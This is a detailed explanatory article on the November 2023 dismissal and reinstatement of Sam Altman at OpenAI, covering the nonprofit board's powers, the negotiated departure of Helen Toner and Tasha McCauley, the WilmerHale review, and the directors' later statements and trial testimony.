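# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's departure from the OpenAI board in November 2023

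## The nonprofit board's powers and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled its for-profit subsidiary. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman returned as chief executive less than five days later, under a deal in which Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats.

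Investors had not appointed Toner or McCauley and could not remove them, which is unusual for directors of a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Both the dismissal and the deal depended on OpenAI's structure at the time.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, could take money from investors and grant equity to employees. Investors agreed in advance to a cap on their returns (100 times their investment, for those in the first round), and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

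Investing in OpenAI did not give backers votes on the nonprofit's board. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., still wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC in September 2025, and OpenAI GP LLC controlled the for-profit side. Microsoft, the largest backer, held a minority economic interest in the operating company at the bottom of this structure. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that a backer of that size would normally ask for a board seat and get it, but the nonprofit did not have to offer one.

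OpenAI had warned investors about this in its August 2018 term sheet, which became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. The case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as something close to a donation. It also told them that the directors' fiduciary duties (legal obligations to act in another party's interest) "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", who were the investors and employees. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at one time, and those who did could not vote where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict.

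It is a little unclear whom the directors were meant to serve. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw a difficulty with this, because the directors also owed the usual duties, including loyalty, to the nonprofit corporation on whose board they sat. The two readings usually agree, since the nonprofit exists to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AI at or beyond the human level) benefits everyone. They can conflict if a director thinks that keeping the organisation alive would damage its purpose, and the directors and executives argued about this in November 2023.

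Dismissing a chief executive was well within the board's role. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage it, and that they may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported, but this part of his testimony was a conventional account of what nonprofit boards do.

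The voting rules come from bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 and filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under these bylaws, the directors ran the organisation as its board and were also its only "members", who in a nonprofit do some of what shareholders do elsewhere, such as electing directors. The members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They could do this by written consent, without meeting or giving notice, if as many members signed as would be needed to win a vote with every member present. With six members, that meant four signatures.

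The board could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, without cause. It could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing, and a meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director, including Altman. The bylaws allowed four directors to avoid both requirements by first signing, as members, to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, they could then unanimously remove Altman as chief executive the same day. This is an interpretation of the bylaws, not an account of what the directors did, because they did not describe their procedure when they announced the dismissal.

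The 2016 bylaws allow no more than seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so by 2023 it had also either changed the bylaws or ignored them. The majority rule seems to have survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), drawing on the court documents, reported Schizer's conclusion that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025.

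### Six directors and four votes

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (president and board chairman) and Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent, meaning they neither worked there nor held equity. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had joined in April 2018.

McCauley joined in November of that year. She testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she understood as a way to resist pressure from investors. She thought the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed.

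OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had studied the AI industry in China, and had earlier advised on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Altman welcomed her understanding of AI "with an emphasis on safety".

The day after the dismissal, the essayist John Loeber questioned the independence of the independent directors in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He argued that Toner and McCauley were likely to vote alike because both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. He objected more sharply to D'Angelo, who was building Poe, a chat service that both used OpenAI's models and competed with them. Loeber did not accuse any of the three of voting for an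 improper reason, and none of this shows that they did.

Loeber's reconstruction from tax filings and archived web pages also explains how four votes became enough. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The remaining six directors did not fill the empty seats.

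The board had shrunk from nine members to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for the dismissal, so it needed the votes of all four other directors, and on 17 November all four voted for it. Loeber suspected that even one of the departed directors could have prevented it. One might have done so by arguing against it or warning Altman, but not by voting, since four is also a majority of seven. Two more directors would have raised the threshold to five.

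In a deposition for the Musk case on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial, he said he had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### Sutskever's memos

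In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever was talking privately with the three independent directors about Altman. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever then described episodes that included a dispute over whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's deployment safety board, and conflicting things Altman had allegedly told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, about how the company would be run.

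Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought termination was the appropriate response.

Much of the evidence was second-hand, a weakness that OpenAI's lawyer drew out at the deposition. Sutskever had heard the GPT-4 Turbo story from Murati and never checked it with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. His memo suggested that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had, and it had not occurred to him to approach several of the people he named. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, however, has said that everything she shared was accurate. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an investigation for The New Yorker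 (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), reports that Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed, so at least for them, the case did not rest on the memos alone.

Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the material, describe "some seventy pages" of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, rather than 52. The figures probably differ because the 52 pages are only the memo about Altman, which was the exhibit shown to Sutskever at his deposition. He confirmed there that he had also written a critical memo about Brockman and sent it to the board. A federal judge ordered him to hand over the Brockman memo later that month, and MLex (2025) quotes her as finding that the board had reviewed it before dismissing Altman. Farrow and Marantz also write of several memos, "one of" them about Altman. If their total covers both, the Brockman memo and any attachments would run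 to about eighteen pages.

### From 17 to 21 November

The public learned almost nothing of this. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023) on Friday 17 November, the directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman had not known the meeting to dismiss Altman was taking place, and he resigned the same day.

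While the directors stayed silent, Altman set up what he later called a "government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, with lawyers, a crisis-communications adviser and members of his executive team. Farrow and Marantz found that his advisers argued publicly for his return and portrayed the dismissal as a coup by "effective altruists", followers of a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

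Over the weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever dated the talks to Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had proposed it. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who ran Anthropic. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea; he remembered the other directors as much more open to it, and Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. This account comes from Sutskever, who opposed the merger and was recalling it nearly two years later. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if that hurt its investors, to avoid a race that neglected safety, which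 makes the idea less surprising.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction could not be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be. Her reply is defensible as a statement of a nonprofit director's duty, which was to the organization's purpose rather than its business. Sutskever allowed that she might be right in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these circumstances qualified.

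On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediating. The talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who had wanted to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, 20 November, staff responded with a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Reported totals vary because people kept signing, but by one count 745 of 770 employees had signed that day. Sutskever, who also signed, feared that the company would collapse, according to Republic World's report on his trial testimony. He publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions.

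With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever after he changed sides. But they could not keep the staff, who now had an obvious place to go, or replace the computing power that Microsoft supplied. In an article quoted by Fortune (2023), Jeremy Kahn wrote that OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. In his view, this had all but given Microsoft control, whatever the governance documents provided. A pending sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was also in doubt.

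Altman was demanding that the directors who had dismissed him resign. But under the bylaws only the sitting directors could elect new ones, so neither he nor Microsoft could install a board without their votes, which were the directors' remaining leverage.

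## The terms of the deal: new directors and a promised investigation

The directors used that leverage on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive at about 10 p.m. Pacific time, according to The Day's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members*. The new initial board would be Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The announcement was three sentences long, and OpenAI was still working out the details. Most of what the public learned about the other terms that week came from reporters' anonymous sources.

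The formal handover came eight days later, on 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Taylor (2023) posted about it on X shortly after 5 p.m. in San Francisco (30 November in UTC). In their messages, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new board and disclosed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, which the first announcement had not mentioned.

### Seats and jobs

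The two sides had been negotiating since Saturday. The directors did not want OpenAI to collapse or its staff to leave for Microsoft, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). But the person said they were unwilling to all resign at once, to put Altman and Brockman back on the board, or to accept new directors who might not stand up to the two men.

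They gave up most of the first point. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed. A source familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking told Axios (*Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, 2023) that they had not come away empty-handed, because D'Angelo kept a seat. His presence had some value, since he had voted for the dismissal and knew the reasons for it. But he now had only one of three votes, so he could not get a decision through the board unless Taylor or Summers agreed with him.

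Sutskever lost his seat even though he had changed sides and signed the staff letter. It is unclear who wanted him off the board. Altman told staff that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and was discussing how Sutskever could continue working at OpenAI.

Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo negotiated jointly and secured assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board, according to a report carried by Today in the Markets. It is unclear how long the assurances were meant to last. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Shear left after about 72 hours of work as interim chief executive.

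The same three directors made sure that the independent investigation OpenAI had announced earlier that week would go ahead despite Altman's return. One of The Day's sources said that it would examine all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. The directors had given the public almost no reasons for what they did, and an outside investigation was the best remaining chance that someone would examine those reasons and report on them.

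The initial board was supposed to be temporary. A source quoted by SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) said its only purpose was to vet and appoint a board of up to nine people, who would "reset the governance of OpenAI". The choice of the first three directors mattered more because they would choose the rest. They would also decide whether to keep the promises made to Toner and McCauley, who would no longer have votes to enforce them. Taylor said at the handover that he intended to step away once the transitional work was finished, but he was still chair in May 2026.

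### Microsoft's observer

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the dismissal minutes before Altman did. On 20 November Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance, telling an interviewer that "surprises are bad". But he left it unclear whether Microsoft would seek directors of its own (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). As a board observer, Microsoft could follow the board's discussions and hear of trouble earlier, but unlike a director it could not vote. It gave up the role in July 2024.

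According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, Microsoft's first investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had contributed 85% of the total. The veto did not cover the choice of the nonprofit's directors, so in November 2023 Microsoft could influence that choice only by persuasion.

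### Choosing Taylor and Summers

Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He had also chaired Twitter's board and led its successful legal fight to make Musk complete his purchase of the company. Summers was a former US Treasury secretary who sat on the boards of the payments firm Block and the software company Skillsoft. The Day's report described both men as the sort of veterans who usually sit on a technology company's board, unlike Toner and McCauley, who knew about AI's effects on society but had not run large corporations. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog group, called Summers's appointment a sign that OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity".

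The sitting directors had the formal authority to choose the new directors, but text messages from 21 November, which became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, show how involved Altman and Microsoft were in the choice.

That morning Altman sent Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, what he called a "positive update, ish". The plan was then for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the board was still Summers, another person and "you three", which suggests that Altman still hoped for a seat that day. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other seats were "still up in air". He asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No".

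Nadella then brought in Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the three executives discussed more than a dozen people. The court first released the messages with most names blacked out. GeekWire later reported on an unredacted version shown during Nadella's testimony in May 2026. The table lists the main candidates.

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives | Joined the board |
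|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Scott: "Strong strong no"; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Venture capitalist, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott: "great"; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney executive, Netflix director | Smith: "solid, thoughtful, calm" | No |
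| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith: "too risky" | November 2023 |

Scott named six others, including Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, and jokingly offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself. On the stand, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. That is a reasonable concern for a business partner, but it has little to do with whether either of them would have been a good director of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity.

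Later that day Altman proposed the three names that OpenAI later announced. He would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation. Smith worried about Summers, whom he considered smart "but so mercurial", and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman said he would accept the arrangement, given his conversations with Summers and where things stood. He wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

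GeekWire called Microsoft's part in this a "shadow veto", and Musk's lawyers used the messages to argue that Microsoft had great influence over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The messages fit both accounts. None of the people Nadella opposed became a director, but no published message shows Microsoft instructing the directors, and Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. Musk's side selected the exhibits to support its case, so they are only part of the record. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims.

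The messages cast more doubt on the new board's independence from Altman. He had spoken with Summers beforehand, helped settle the list of directors, and proposed the person who would oversee an investigation of his own conduct. In his message to staff on 29 November, he thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. In the same sentence he thanked his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who had supported him in the talks.

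Still, Altman probably would not have chosen this board. It included a director who had just voted to dismiss him and excluded both him and Brockman, and he privately called the arrangement "bullshit." He seems instead to have been relaying a compromise from the talks and checking it with his most important ally. The messages don't show who first suggested Taylor or Summers, or what Toner and McCauley knew about Microsoft's part in the discussion. The departing directors had wanted people who might stand up to Altman, and they accepted Taylor and Summers.

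Nobody in the exchange seems to have looked for candidates with knowledge of AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He described the old board's handling of the dismissal as "amateur city" and said he had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity".

### The WilmerHale review

Altman had told staff that all three members of the initial board would oversee "an independent review of recent events", but only Taylor and Summers did, as a Special Committee. There was good reason to leave out D'Angelo, who was a witness to the dismissal and had voted for it. His exclusion meant, however, that nobody from the prior board supervised the investigation its members had negotiated.

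The committee interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 announced that it had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, a large American firm. Some outsiders were sceptical from the start. Simon Gaugush told Bloomberg Law that the investigation "feels more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He said this before there were any findings, so he was guessing at the investigation's purpose rather than criticising its work.

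WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. They considered the management and governance issues raised with the prior board and others they found themselves. The committee did not list these issues in the summary OpenAI published.

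According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to his dismissal. It concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November, in which they wrote that Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

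WilmerHale criticised the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders and without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. This agrees with Sutskever's later testimony that the process was rushed and that he had not checked some of the claims in his memo.

The firm also found that the board's decision had not stemmed from worries about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This contradicted a popular explanation of the dismissal, which some of Altman's supporters had encouraged. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, had written that week that the directors were misapplying their "religion of 'effective altruism'".

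The finding concerns the directors' motives and does not establish that OpenAI's products were safe. Honesty and safety are also harder to separate than its wording implies. A director could have cared about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, which Sutskever had described in his memo, because of what it suggested about Altman's candour, without thinking that the model was dangerous. But the same director would have had trouble overseeing safety while doubting what Altman said about it.

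WilmerHale found that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both sides could take comfort from these findings because they settle very little. The board could dismiss a chief executive without cause, and conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal can still be a fair reason for it. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had lied to the directors, which was their main complaint.

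After reviewing the findings, the Special Committee recommended endorsing the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said. Fortune (2024) put this endorsement near the top of its report, but the conclusion was the new board's, and OpenAI did not attribute any such judgement to WilmerHale in its summary.

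### The missing report

The only account OpenAI gave the public was a press release of about 800 words. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that there was no written report. In an interview about the article, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that WilmerHale's findings were "kept to oral briefings".

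Farrow contrasted the lack of a written report with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports of hundreds of pages. He said that many of the legal experts he interviewed found the lack of a report extraordinary, and that it shocked many people at OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Enron and WorldCom were public companies that collapsed after enormous accounting frauds, and the Special Committee's summary contains no suggestion of anything like that at OpenAI. There are also ordinary reasons to prefer an oral briefing, such as the risk that an opponent in a lawsuit will demand a written report. But the departing directors had made the investigation a condition of leaving, and without a report, neither they nor anyone else outside the committee's briefings could check whether the summary fairly described what the lawyers had found.

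Accounts also differ on who heard the briefings. OpenAI's summary mentioned only that WilmerHale had briefed the Special Committee several times. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing, and Altman said he believed that "everyone who joined the board after" had. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought the claim appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Farrow also said that some board members believed the briefing should have happened, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's account.

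The evidence favours the anonymous source, but not conclusively. Altman was speaking about other people's briefings, and he said only that he believed the claim. Taylor and Summers defended the investigation in May 2024, writing that WilmerHale had examined the issues thoroughly, but that does not settle whether later directors heard the results. The answer could matter legally if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because Delaware law gives shareholders a way to demand a company's internal records, as Farrow pointed out.

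### Altman's return to the board

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review had ended and that Altman would rejoin the board, after less than four months off it. The new directors did not honour the assurances about his seat if Toner and McCauley had understood them as lasting, but did if the two had expected him to stay away only until the investigation was over. Fortune reported that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but OpenAI's statement named only Altman, and GeekWire's list of directors in May 2026 did not include Brockman.

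The board elected three other directors at the same time. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested to Altman in November, had led the Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The first four people to join the initial board therefore included Microsoft's candidate and Altman. Nadella's suggestion does not prove that he secured Desmond-Hellmann's place, since the board had more than three months to consider her and her experience of running a very large nonprofit was relevant.

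OpenAI also announced new corporate guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing, and more board committees, including one for mission and strategy. The hotline gave staff a way to raise the kind of complaint that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors in a disappearing email. They would now be raising it with an organisation whose board again included Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of its seven directors who had voted to dismiss him.

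## What Toner and McCauley said on leaving and afterwards

Toner resigned on the day of the handover and said very little about why. She announced her departure in five short messages on X (hlntnr, 2023) at 5:20 p.m. San Francisco time on 29 November (1:20 a.m. UTC on 30 November). McCauley does not appear to have made her own public statement at the time.

### Five posts on X

Toner wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which was the directors' job. The four directors had already given much the same reason in an internal memo when they appointed Shear, blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". Sutskever signed that memo shortly before he changed sides.

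Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work, which many people had assumed was their motive. She said the incoming board had promised to supervise "a full independent review". She gave no details herself, perhaps because the review seemed likely at that point to reveal them.

Robison (2023) pointed out in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner did not mention Altman by name. She also gave no example of what had gone wrong and did not defend how the directors had handled the dismissal. One person replied that she had used five posts to say "literally nothing", and the reply got almost as many likes as her announcement. Bilawal Sidhu, who interviewed her for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), explained that she had been following advice to keep quiet during the investigation.

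Toner said a little more in a Wall Street Journal interview published on 7 December. According to Robison's account, she said that the dismissal had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and was meant to "strengthen OpenAI". She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had pressured her during the crisis, telling her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Toner called this an intimidation tactic.

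The lawyer had a point, since the nonprofit would have lost its most valuable asset and its main way of pursuing the mission. But the directors' duty was to the mission, not the company, and Toner told the Journal that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission". Sutskever later recalled her saying much the same. This does not mean she wanted the company destroyed. The AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors showed their good faith by bringing Altman back and giving up their seats instead of letting OpenAI fall apart.

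### The Economist article and the podcast

On 26 May 2024, more than two months after the WilmerHale review ended, Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* in The Economist. They wrote that they had joined the board hoping that OpenAI could offer a blueprint for responsible AI development, but had since concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, where a nonprofit with a public mission stayed in charge. In their view, self-governance had failed even there, so governments needed to regulate.

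Toner and McCauley also blamed Altman, writing in a passage quoted by The Decoder that his long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They stood by his dismissal. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's ability to govern itself.

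Profit incentives and Altman's conduct are different explanations, and they point to different remedies. If the main problem was Altman, a more candid chief executive might have made the structure work. The events of November 2023 are better evidence for the argument about incentives, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not hold out against the staff and Microsoft. But this is only one case, and a board that had explained itself to the staff might have fared better, so it is weak evidence that no company could govern itself.

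Toner gave more specific allegations in the podcast interview, released on 28 May. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying". Her examples were:

- The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, while he was presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
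- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked.
- He lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper in October 2023. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, described the paper as more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's.

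Toner said she could not share every example, and that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one of them. She argued that after enough such incidents, the directors could no longer believe him. This is a reasonable way to lose trust in someone, but outsiders cannot easily check her argument because they see only a few of the incidents, and each may look minor.

She also said two executives had come to the directors that October with their own complaints. They described a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", said Altman would not change, and sent screenshots. She did not name them, but the description fits Sutskever and Murati. She thought they had since tried to play down what they told the directors.

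Toner explained that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plans because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. This partly answers WilmerHale's criticism that they gave no warning, but it does not explain why they said so little once he was gone. Toner later suggested in her deposition that Murati was part of the reason. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes her as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had not wanted to tell her team how her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

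Toner said employees had heard there were only two options: Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. Some stood to make a lot of money from the share sale, and others feared he would retaliate if they opposed him. She pointed out that the final deal matched neither option.

Toner made a weaker claim when she said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has rejected the word "fired" and says Altman agreed to leave when he had to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Either way, his departure from Y Combinator has little to do with what he told OpenAI's directors.

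### The new board's reply

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events at OpenAI, and wrote that both women had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review. They said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They regretted that Toner was still revisiting matters the review had examined. Kachwala reported that they agreed with the main recommendation of Toner and McCauley's article, that AI needs effective regulation.

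The two new directors' praise for Altman is weak evidence about the earlier dispute. Neither man had been on the board before November 2023, and Altman had a strong reason to be candid with them because he had just got his job back after being dismissed over doubts about his candour.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few people expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world, so the failure to tell the board looks less serious than it does in hindsight. But they did not claim that anyone had told the directors.

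They also made a broader claim than WilmerHale had. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman, but the finding they cited concerned "product safety or security".

### The depositions

Toner and McCauley gave depositions for *Musk v. Altman* in 2025, and the jury watched recordings of them in May 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the jury watched Toner's on Wednesday 6 May. It watched McCauley's the next day.

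Toner repeated under oath much of what she had said on the podcast. She testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge that she had not been surprised to learn of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch. She is close to Musk, but her account agrees with those of both former directors on this point.

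Deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) give more detail about the startup fund. At a dinner, other guests asked D'Angelo whether the fund created conflicts with OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out how it worked, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. OpenAI ended his ownership in April 2024, according to Channel Futures. The remaining dispute is whether he had deliberately kept it from the directors.

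Toner also described two episodes about who sat on the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably leave. The directors had recently agreed that close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models was an unacceptable conflict. Toner objected because D'Angelo's product, Poe, used other companies' models, and Brockman then offered a different reason for removing him. Altman agreed to discuss the problem with D'Angelo, but Toner later found out that he had never tried to solve it. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Loeber, who had no part in the dispute, also objected to Poe.

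In the other episode, Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead.

The directors had also been trying to appoint an AI safety expert, and had considered the researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with the lawyer questioning her that Altman had stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock. She recalled that he generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead.

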